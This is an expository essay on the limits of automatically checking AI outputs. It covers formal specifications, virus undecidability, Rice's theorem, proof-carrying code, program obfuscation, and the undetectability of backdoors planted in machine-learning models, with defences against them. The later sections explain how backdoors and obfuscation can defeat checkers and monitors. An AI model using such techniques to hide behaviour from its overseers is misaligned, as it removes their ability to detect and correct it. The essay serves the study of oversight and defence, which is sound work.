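# Machine-Checkable and Human-Interpreted AI Outputs: How Much Oversight Can Be Automated

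## The claim that malicious code is easy to recognise

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what AI systems produce and do, and correcting or stopping them when something is wrong. AI systems now write programs, mathematical proofs, research reports and assessments of other AI systems, and people cannot read all of it carefully. How much of the checking machines can do depends on the output. A *machine-checkable* output is one that a program can accept or reject against a stated criterion without judging what it means. A *human-interpreted* output is one whose quality or safety can be settled only by someone judging what it means.

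Suppose a company asks an AI system to write a program that sorts lists of numbers and a memo on whether the company's next model is safe to release. The program is twenty lines of code, and engineers can run it on a thousand lists while a second program compares each answer with the right one. In the ten-page memo, the AI system argues that the model is safe, based on test results, experiments on smaller models and some reasoning about how far those experiments apply to the new model. A program could confirm that the memo's figures match the logs, but whether the evidence supports the conclusion is a matter of judgement, and two competent readers may disagree about it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call this kind of judgement an *overall safety assessment*, meaning an estimate, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely an AI system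 is to be unsafe.

People often conclude from such contrasts that code is easy to check, and that malicious code in particular is easy to recognise. This is more a common assumption than any one writer's thesis, and there are good reasons for it. The text of a program determines what it will do with a given input. Engineers can run code, unlike a memo, as often as they like on an isolated machine where it can do no damage. Programmers also have settled standards for what counts as working code. Software companies have always employed careless programmers, and now and then hostile ones, and they cope by having colleagues of about the same ability review and test the work.

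Parts of the assumption appear in print. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists coding among the tasks where checking is easier than solving, because generated code "can be verified by compiling and running it", though for larger systems it claims this only "to an extent". In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe that the first widely adopted AI products clustered where people can verify outputs in seconds, including "short bursts of code". The AI researcher Jason Wei also argues, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His conditions for a verifiable task include that everyone agrees what a good solution is and that checking is fast, which is roughly what people mean when they call code easy to check.

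The closest thing to a public statement of the claim that malicious code is easy to recognise comes from a US appeals court. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), a dispute between two makers of security software, the Ninth Circuit majority wrote that "whether software qualifies as malware is largely a question of objective fact".

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, describe the contrast between the program and the memo as one between *crisp* and *fuzzy* tasks. Jan Leike drew this distinction in a November 2024 post in the online newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Crisp tasks have clear criteria that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack them. Bowkis and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They put proving a mathematical result and "writing code for an experiment"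 at the crisp end, and they count working out the implications of a research paper as fuzzy.

A fuzzy task can be easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an arrangement of coloured dots a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can recognise one at a glance. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement goes wrong systematically, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of such tasks. A result can also be expensive to check but easy to judge, as when checking it means repeating a month-long computation. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual split into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks to splitting all birds into ravens and non-ravens.

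Some code is also hard to check automatically. Programming competitions have an automatic judge that runs every entry against prepared tests, but code for an experiment usually has no such judge, so someone has to decide whether it measures what the researcher meant to measure. Long software jobs often require similar judgement. *benchmarking real work*, a proposal for better tests of AI coding ability, warns that benchmarks such as HCAST contain too few fuzzy tasks and may therefore overestimate how well AI systems handle long pieces of work.

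So knowing that an output is code settles little. A person who asks whether a program is all right may want to know whether it does what somebody asked, whether it does anything else, or whether somebody meant harm by it. These questions can easily have different answers. A program can sort lists correctly and also copy every list to a stranger's server. It can delete the user's files because its author misread the instructions or intended the deletion.

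### Does the code do what someone asked?

A machine can check whether an output does what someone asked for once they have written the request down precisely. That written statement is the *specification*, and the program that tests the output against it is the *checker*. Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. In *Formal Specification*, part of Kevin Sullivan's Lean course, the specification is a mathematical statement about the program. The programmer supplies a proof of that statement, and Lean's type checker checks the proof.

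The obvious specification for sorting, that no number in the result may be smaller than the one before it, is badly flawed. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Requiring a non-empty result would not fix the flaw, since the program could return the first number and throw away the rest.

The repair, which Sullivan gives in *Specifications in Practice*, is a further condition: the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. The counting matters. Without it a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose a number on the way. Nor would the permutation condition do by itself, because a program that hands the list back untouched satisfies it. The full specification of a sorting function *f* is then:

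*For every list* xs, f(xs) *is in non-decreasing order and* f(xs) *is a permutation of* xs.

Running a sorting program can never establish that it works for every list. *Sort*, a chapter of an online Princeton textbook on verified algorithms, tests its program on the first eleven digits of pi and gets the right answer, but a program that gave that same answer to every input would also pass. The chapter's program uses insertion sort, which takes the first number off the list, sorts the rest, and then inserts the number where it belongs. The proof that it works for every list needs two facts about a single insertion: inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, and it adds that number and changes nothing else. An empty list is already sorted, and the two facts show that if the program is right for lists of one length, it is also right for lists one longer, so it is right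 for all lists. The checker confirms each step without using any information about what sorting is for.

A *sound checker* never accepts an output that breaks the specification, but it may well reject good ones. For example, a checker that requires a proof will reject a correct sorting program submitted without one. Testing has the opposite weakness, because a finite set of tests will accept any faulty program whose faults it doesn't trigger.

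Even a sound check depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything it relies on but does not verify. For the sorting program, this includes the checker itself, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them. A compiler defect could make a proved program return an unsorted list even though the proof is valid.

*Specification fidelity* is how well the formal specification matches what people meant, and the empty list shows what happens when it is poor. *Sort* says bluntly that nobody can prove they have the right specification, because the requirement begins as an informal idea in somebody's head. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It advises stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. It does this for "in order", once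 by comparing neighbouring numbers and once by comparing any two positions in the list. This is a good way to catch careless errors, but it would not help someone who had forgotten that the output must be a permutation of the input, since both versions would omit that requirement.

### Does it do anything else?

The sorting specification constrains only the list that the program returns. It does not limit running time, so a program that took a century to sort ten numbers would satisfy it. In Lean, an ordinary function from lists to lists can only return a list, which rules out many kinds of malicious behaviour. In most programming languages, a sorting function can also read files or send data over a network before returning a perfectly sorted list, and no test of that list would reveal that it had done so.

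A machine can help check whether a program does anything beyond its intended task if someone states a limit it can test, such as "the program opens no network connection" or "the program writes to no file outside this folder". These limits are specifications of the program's effects rather than its results. But a list of forbidden effects covers only those its author thought of. A stricter rule would permit a few named effects and forbid all others, though someone must still decide whether the permitted effects are harmless. That can be difficult, because a backup program and a program that steals files both read a user's files and send copies to another computer.

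### Did anyone intend harm?

Official definitions of malicious code rely heavily on purpose or permission, which also distinguish a backup from a theft. The glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects definitions from many government documents. One covers software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Another covers a program that someone inserts, usually covertly, "with the intent of compromising" the victim's data. Most of the entries use similar criteria, though a few only list viruses, worms and other types of malicious code.

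Neither permission nor purpose is a property of the code. The same backup program is a service if the computer's owner installs it and spyware if an intruder does. A machine could check permission by comparing the program's actions with a record of what the owner had authorised, which would serve as another specification. But a machine could not test purpose, which people infer from circumstances such as who wrote the program, what they told others about it, and who stood to gain.

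The malware ruling shows how quickly the label "malicious" becomes contentious. In October 2016 the security company Malwarebytes began labelling two products of its competitor Enigma "malicious" and "threats", after eight years of not doing so. Enigma sued for false advertising, which requires a false statement of fact, and the trial court dismissed the case because it considered the labels opinions. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. The majority reasoned that malware is software created with the intent to gain unauthorised access for a "nefarious purpose", and saw no reason why a court could not determine that objectively.

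The majority may be right that these labels are objective, but a machine may still not be able to determine from a program whether they apply. Courts routinely establish intent as a fact, but they do it by hearing witnesses and reading correspondence. Judge Bumatay, dissenting, disputed even that the labels are objective, and described them as covering "a spectrum of digital features with no verifiable line to cross". The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, picks out the dissent's best example, adware. The majority had accepted adware as a kind of malware, but it often comes bundled with free software and shows advertisements to users who have agreed to them.

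The ruling decided only that Enigma's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. In June 2024 the trial court let the case proceed. The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that security companies would now avoid labelling one another's products even where the label was deserved.

Cryptography offers a cleaner example, involving numbers instead of a program. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help to secure much of the web. Their parameters derive from seed numbers that apparently came from the National Security Agency, according to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda. Anyone could read the seeds, but the agency had not explained them, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. They had some reason to, since the agency had planted a backdoor in a different standard, a random-number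 generator called Dual_EC, as the security writer Bruce Schneier's site notes in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023). Inspecting the published values could not establish the intent behind them, which required evidence about how the seeds were produced. According to the same piece, finding the input that produced the seeds would seriously weaken the theory that someone had generated the curves maliciously.

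Security companies cannot wait for evidence of that kind, so they use detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a file is malicious from its features and behaviour. Four terms are useful for describing how well a detector performs. Microsoft, for example, uses such terms to report results for Project Ire, its AI system for classifying software. *Recall* is the share of malicious files that the detector catches. The *false-negative rate* is the share of malicious files that it misses, so the two add up to 100%. *Precision* is the share of flagged files that are malicious. The *base rate* is the share of all examined files that are malicious. When it is very low, even a detector that seldom errs may flag more harmless files than harmful ones. Someone must decide which files in the sample are malicious before any of these figures can be calculated.

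## Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus

Even if everyone agreed exactly which programs count as malicious, so that nobody had to weigh intent or permission, no detector could be right about every program. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved this for viruses in the 1980s.

Cohen had the idea for an experimental virus on 3 November 1983 and wrote it for a weekly seminar on computer security. Len Adleman came up with the name "virus". The administrators of a Unix system approved five trials, which did no damage. In each one, the virus gave Cohen full rights over the machine in under an hour. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

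*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of the virus, perhaps in a changed form. The definition does not require harm. One of Cohen's examples is a useful virus that asks the user's permission and compresses program files, which could save over half the space they take up. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is also a virus by this definition. A detector therefore only has to determine whether a program will copy itself into other programs, which is a narrower task than recognising malice.

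### The contradiction

The proof uses no facts about infection, so a harmless action serves just as well. Suppose somebody has written a detector D. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly returns "yes" if that program will ever print "hello" and "no" if it will not. Anyone who has D can then write the following program:

```
program contrary:
    if D(contrary) = "yes" then
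        stop
    else
        print "hello"
```

The program *contrary* starts by running D on *contrary*'s own text. It can do this because D is a program and can form part of a larger one, and a program can be given access to its own text. If D returns "yes", *contrary* stops without printing anything, so "yes" was wrong. If D returns "no", *contrary* prints "hello", so "no" was wrong. D always returns one or the other, so it is wrong about *contrary* in either case. But D was supposed to be right about every program, so no such D can exist.

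Cohen's proof uses a program that infects others exactly when the detector classifies it as not a virus, so the detector is always wrong about it. Repairing the detector doesn't help, because someone can write another such program for the repaired version. Whether a program is a virus is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every input.

Juan Tapiador's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) stresses that this argument covers only detectors that read a program's text, and that ruling out detectors that run the program takes a further argument. Cohen argued that a virus may infect only when it receives particular inputs, so the detector would have to work out which inputs those are, which is the original problem again. David Evans gives a simpler illustration in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. A test that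 runs a program for a million steps cannot distinguish a program that runs forever from one that stops at step 1,000,001, and a longer test fails in the same way on a program that stops just after the test ends.

### Rice's theorem

Printing and infection are two cases of a general result that predates computer viruses by three decades. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated it for sets of numbers that programs generate. For programs it comes to this:

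*If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.*

"What a program computes" means the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Sorting every list correctly is a property of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program's text is shorter than a hundred lines, which a machine can check by counting, because two programs of different lengths can give identical outputs. It also excludes properties that all programs or no programs have, since a checker could give the same answer every time.

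The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. If a checker could decide whether any program sorts correctly, it could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program A, we can write a program T that receives a list, runs A, discards A's output and then sorts the list by a method known to work. T sorts correctly if A stops, but never returns anything if A runs forever. The checker's answer about T would therefore reveal whether A stops, so no such checker can exist. The same construction works for other properties, except that if a program that never answers already has the property, T ends by imitating a program that lacks it.

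Rice's theorem strictly concerns a program's outputs, but much of what people fear is what a program does while running, such as deleting a file or opening a network connection. Evans shows that the argument also applies to such actions by constructing a program that runs another program, A, and then infects a file, so that it behaves like a virus only if A stops. Because A might infect files itself, Evans redirects everything A writes to temporary copies, which the system destroys afterwards.

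So even a perfect specification does not give a machine a general way to decide whether programs meet it. This applies to both the sorting specification and a rule against network connections. But Rice also noted that "special methods for particular functions" would exist. In the proof that insertion sort works, for example, a person found an argument about one program, and the checker only had to confirm it.

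### Viruses that no algorithm detects without error

Although no program can detect every virus, Cohen thought that any individual virus could be detected. The simplest virus in the 1987 paper writes 1234567 as the first line of every file it infects, so a scanner can find it by looking for that line. Cohen (1984), an earlier version of the text, concludes in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected".

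Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that this is true only if the scanner may raise false alarms. They describe a virus whose copies vary so much that any detection program could appear inside one of them. For each detector there is a program, built like *contrary*, that stops if the detector flags it and otherwise spreads as a copy of the virus. Cohen had proved that every detector is wrong about some virus, and Chess and White proved that every detector is wrong about this one, even if analysts have a sample and understand it completely. A detector that catches every copy must also flag some program that only stops. The result still holds if flagging a program infected with some other virus no longer counts as an error.

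Chess and White did not think this mattered much in practice. The program that triggers the false alarm is closely related to a working virus, and they argued that no user would object to a scanner that flagged it. Scanners already raise false alarms on an enormous number of possible programs that nobody will ever have on a computer. Users want a scanner that catches every copy that can spread and flags hardly any of the virus-free programs that actually exist.

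The proofs so far put no limit on a program's length. Spinellis (2003) asked how hard detection is when the virus is already known and its length is bounded, which is closer to what a commercial scanner does. Searching for one fixed pattern is fast, taking at most about as many steps as there are characters in the file and the pattern together. But Spinellis proved that reliably identifying viruses that rewrite themselves is *NP-complete*, which makes it one of a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

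The proof goes through satisfiability, another problem in that family. Given a formula made of true-or-false variables, is there a choice of values that makes it true? One of Spinellis's examples is

(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀.

Two variables allow four choices, and only one of them, *x*₀ false and *x*₁ true, satisfies the formula. Sixty variables would allow more than 10¹⁸. Spinellis describes a self-copying program in which each generation tries the next choice and passes on a record of whether any choice has worked so far. A file that looks like the final generation, with the record set to "true", is a genuine descendant only if some choice satisfies the formula, so a fast and reliable detector for this virus would also solve satisfiability quickly.

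A scanner can avoid this work by ignoring the record and flagging every file of the same general form. Its running time is then proportional to the file's length. It is sometimes wrong, but Spinellis expects that users would tolerate the errors, because harmless programs rarely match the pattern of a known virus if the pattern is long enough. He estimates that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains every possible four-byte sequence, so a scanner using patterns that short would flag harmless music files.

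### What the theorems leave open

Cohen and Rice proved that no checker can both always answer and always be right about every program in a general-purpose language. Most practical checkers drop at least one of these requirements.

A sound checker gives up being right about good programs. Suppose the rule is that a program must never send data over the network, and that the programming language has a single instruction, `send`, for doing so. The checker rejects any program whose text contains `send`. It never accepts a program that breaks the rule, because a program without that instruction has no way to send anything. Now consider this program:

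```
debug = "no"
read n
if debug = "yes" then
    send n to the developer
print n + 1
```

The programmer used the `send` line during testing and then switched it off. Nothing in the program ever changes `debug`, so the program only adds one to a number and prints the result, but the checker still rejects it.

A better checker could track the value of `debug` and accept the program, but however much it is improved, it will always reject some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem, is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so test runs of any practical length would find nothing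 wrong. A sound checker would need a proof of the conjecture to approve the program.

Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict the programming language. The original language of the Berkeley Packet Filter, a system for running small programs inside an operating system, allowed no loops. A program without loops runs each instruction at most once, so it always stops and the halting problem does not arise. However, the restriction makes some useful programs awkward or impossible to write.

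Real computers are restricted too, since their memory is finite. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible states. If a program runs for longer than that, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. In principle, then, a checker could settle every question about such a machine by running the program for 2^*m* steps. For 300 bits of memory that is about 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the method has little practical value.

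The last possibility is to accept mistakes in both directions. In the original paper, Cohen suggested a detector that would catch many viruses but miss some and flag some harmless programs. A detector could be right about nearly every program that people actually encounter without contradicting the theorems, but how close existing detectors come has to be measured.

### Proof-carrying code

A program is easier to check if its producer has to show that it is safe. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) develops this idea for programs from untrusted sources. The receiver publishes a *safety policy*, which states precisely which operations the program may perform and under what conditions. The producer sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver checks the proof and, if it is valid, runs the program without monitoring it.

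An example in Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, shows what such a proof involves. An operating system keeps a table in which each entry consists of a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The policy therefore supplies this assumption:

*if tag ≠ 0, then the data word is writable.*

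Suppose the user's program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. The receiver mechanically computes a *verification condition* from the instructions, a logical statement whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. Here the condition is that the tag is readable and that, if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable. Both parts follow directly from the policy, so the proof is very short. A program that wrote to the data word without checking the tag would have a stronger condition, that the data word is always writable. This does not follow from the policy, so the program's author could not supply a valid proof.

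The producer does not have to be honest. If somebody alters the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The receiver only checks whether a given proof is valid, and it rejects even safe programs that come without one. This method does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because the receiver never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

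Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that choose which network messages an application receives. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the receiver had to do it only once per program. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in the Berkeley system, which interpreted each instruction and checked every memory access as the program ran.

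Writing the proofs was the hard part. Necula and Lee generated them automatically for the packet filters, which contained no loops. For a program with loops, someone generally has to find an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, and Necula called this the main difficulty. He doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size, and thought it more promising to have compilers produce the proofs as they translate the code.

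The receiver must still trust the proof checker, the procedure that computes the verification condition, and the policy. The checker can be small, since a simple version of its core takes only a couple of pages of code. The policy is a specification, so it may not capture everything the receiver wants. For example, a packet filter that satisfies a policy about memory access may still select the wrong packets.

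### The 2026 theorems about AI agents

Two papers from 2026 apply impossibility arguments of this kind to AI systems. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers interactions that each consist of an input, an AI system's output and a policy that the output should satisfy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an interaction is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan assumes a fixed verifier that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. Hasan proves that, once *n* is large enough, this verifier cannot prove the combined statement that an interaction complies with the policy and has complexity greater than *n*.

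Hasan's conclusion from this, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity, does not follow. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain threshold, so the second half of the combined statement is unprovable by itself. But a verifier can certify compliance without proving that half. For example, if a policy requires every reply to contain an even number of characters, about half of all replies comply, including extremely complex ones, and a program can check each one by counting. The paper therefore adds nothing to what Rice's theorem shows about checking whether an output is safe.

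Pérez-Acle's paper is about a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The programs are in a general-purpose language, with no limit on time or memory. The rules cover only the programs' observable behavior, and the gatekeeper must back each decision with finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle treats as separate questions whether such evidence can show that a program breaks a rule and whether it can show that a program obeys it.

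Every violation of the rule "never perform the forbidden action" can be proved by running the program until the action occurs. However, no system of evidence can certify every safe program, because the next step might always be the forbidden one. For two other rules, no system of evidence can certify every compliant program or prove every violation. The first requires a program's published output to be the same whatever the value of a secret, and the second requires the program to eventually answer every request. Under the first rule, for example, if the output for one value of the secret stops before the output for another, an observer cannot tell whether it has ended or is merely slow.

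Pérez-Acle credits most of the ingredients to earlier work. Rice's theorem already implies that no gatekeeper can classify every program correctly, and an extension called the Rice–Shapiro theorem describes which properties of a program's outputs finite evidence can confirm. The paper applies that description to visible actions, which makes it somewhat useful in practice. For example, evidence can confirm that a program followed the rule "publish a signed record before acting", because nothing the program does later can undo it. Pérez-Acle also shows that any sound system of certificates fails to certify some safe program about the same size as the system's verifier. This program, which resembles *contrary*, performs the forbidden action only if it finds a certificate of its own safety, so a sound system can never issue one.

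The result about time limits goes furthest beyond Rice's theorem, which doesn't cover programs that must stop by a deadline. If every program may run for at most *T* steps, a gatekeeper can decide whether a program breaks the rule in that time by running it in isolation for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must spend roughly *T* steps on some programs, even if it reads the code instead of running it, assuming a computer on which one program can simulate another efficiently. The proof adapts a standard argument from complexity theory, again using a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. A faster gatekeeper must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

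Such programs are rare unless somebody sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while running it for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Running for 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But when Pérez-Acle took eight gatekeepers and built a program to defeat each one, seven were wrong at every time limit tried. These included one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that ran the program for half the time allowed. The eighth, which ran the program for the full time, was always right.

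## What cryptography proves about hiding a program's purpose

Cohen's and Rice's theorems hold even if nobody tries to hide anything. A hostile author can also use *obfuscation*, rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Programmers have done this informally for decades, often for innocent reasons such as stopping customers from modifying a game. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) compares these obfuscated programs to the Caesar cipher because people regularly break them. Cryptographers wanted to know whether anyone could scramble a program so well that unscrambling it would be as hard as breaking modern encryption.

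### Black-box obfuscation

The most ambitious goal is to make a program's text useless to anyone who can already run the program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, defined this precisely. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that meets three conditions:

- O(P) gives the same output as P for every input.
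- O(P) is not vastly longer or slower than P. Its length and running time may grow only as a polynomial of the original's.
- Whatever anyone can efficiently work out from the text of O(P), they could also work out efficiently by running P on inputs of their choice, without seeing any text.

The last condition is the *virtual black box* property. Barak and colleagues used a weak version of it, which covers only yes-or-no questions. For every efficient analyst A who reads the text, there must be an efficient analyst S who can only run the program and who answers "yes" almost equally often:

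|Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S(running P) = yes]| is negligible.

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as programs get longer.

An obfuscator that made reading a program no more informative than testing it would weaken oversight, because tests easily miss behaviour that only a rare input triggers. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

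The idea of the proof needs two small programs. Choose two random strings of *k* bits, α and β, and keep them secret:

```
program lock(x):
    if x = α then return β
    else return a string of zeros

program tester(p):
    run program p on input α
    if the result is β then return 1
    else return 0
```

Anyone who has the texts of both programs, however scrambled, can run *tester* on the text of *lock* and get 1. Replacing *lock* with a program that always returns zeros changes the result to 0, unless β is all zeros, which is very unlikely. So anyone with the texts can tell whether they have *lock* or the all-zeros program.

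An analyst who can only run the programs has no text to give to *tester*. They can tell *lock* from the program that always returns zeros only by guessing α, which has about 10³⁰ possible values when *k* = 100. The scrambled text therefore reveals something that running the programs doesn't. Barak and colleagues then extended the argument to a single program. Their final, stronger version shows that, for certain programs, anyone who obtains any equivalent program can efficiently reconstruct the original source code, even if the obfuscator had unlimited computing time.

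The theorem shows only that some programs resist attempts to hide their purpose, and Barak and colleagues call their own example "somewhat contrived". This gives an overseer limited help, because a hostile author can choose the program and needs only one whose purpose can be hidden well.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also suggested weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. The one that became important is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, usually shortened to iO:

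*If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell an obfuscated copy of one from an obfuscated copy of the other.*

For example, a program can add the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time or compute *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If somebody pads the two programs to the same length and obfuscates one of them, nobody can work out which method it uses. The guarantee covers only the method, and anyone can still run the program to see its answers. If an obfuscated program misbehaves on one input in ten, a few dozen random tests will very probably expose it. A program that misbehaves on one input in a trillion is much more worrying, because those tests will almost certainly miss it.

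For years nobody knew whether iO was possible, and many attempts to build it failed. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to construct it if four problems that cryptographers had already studied are as hard as they appear to be. Two of these involve solving linear equations that contain random errors. The third concerns the *pairings* used in some elliptic-curve cryptography, and the fourth concerns whether extremely simple circuits can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. The construction would not be secure against a large quantum computer, which could break the pairings. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say it is an open question whether any form of iO would be, and note that all the current candidates based on lattices rely on new assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

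iO is unusable for ordinary software in 2026. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) explains that the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) presents a newer scheme that speeds up one step by an estimated factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, but other steps are still far too slow, and the scheme's security depends on a new assumption. The paper's abstract, revised in June 2026, still describes iO as "far from practical".

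*The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, in the newsletter Zero Knowledge, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit with working code can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only sixteen possible inputs, so a table of all its answers would need just sixteen entries. The team behind that work aimed to reach 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026, according to the roadmap on PSE's *Machina iO* page. A third approach gives up proofs based on well-structured mathematical problems and relies on experts trying and failing to break it, as hash functions do. Its designers hope that AI can compress the three decades that hash functions needed into a few years. Vitalik Buterin (2026) called this "a wild and risky bet" in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, published in August.

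### Undetectable backdoors in AI models

Hiding a backdoor in a machine-learning model can be much easier, because nobody expects to read a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make the model approve any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it could sell this service to applicants.

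The paper proves two main theorems. The first applies when a bank can run the model but not examine its weights. If secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe they do, a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. Seeing some of the doctored applications doesn't help someone who lacks the key produce a new one.

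The second theorem covers a bank that has the model's architecture, all its weights and the training data. For two training methods, no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from an honestly trained one. If half of the models had such backdoors, the best efficient test would be right about half the time. For one method, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, an assumption that also supports much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find certain faint patterns planted in random data.

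In one respect this is worse for oversight than Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus. Cohen's theorem allows a detector to be right about nearly every program people actually encounter, whereas here every efficient detector fails on typical models from the backdoored family. But the second theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer, and modern language models have many. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this kind of result to a class of deep networks, but only with restrictions on their layers. Their backdoor is of a different kind, which makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. They also point out that for one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can do better than one who has it. Nobody has yet proved that a language model trained in the usual way can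 contain a backdoor that no efficient test would find.

### When a defender can win

An overseer may not need to know whether a model contains a backdoor, as long as something catches the input that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
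2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could start from a function that already had a backdoor and remove it, and the defender could not tell which version was the original.

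With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − *dε*, up to a constant factor on *dε*. The *VC dimension* *d* measures how flexible the class of functions available to the attacker is. It is the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Defence works if the backdoor affects few enough inputs compared with this flexibility. The defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function's answers, and learns a new function from them. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of a thousand has at most a 0.1% chance of including an affected one, so the new function will probably have learned only the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with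 the suspect function.

This strategy can be too slow to be practical. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions can be learned efficiently. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree computes its output by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and a random input has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching a given endpoint 40 tests deep. A defender can therefore reject any input that gets suspiciously deep into the tree.

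For general programs, however, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing if iO and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. This holds even when the defender has the complete program and the triggering input. So iO can hide what a program does on one secret input as well as how it computes. This limits what any general defence could guarantee, but iO is too slow for anyone to carry out such an attack today.

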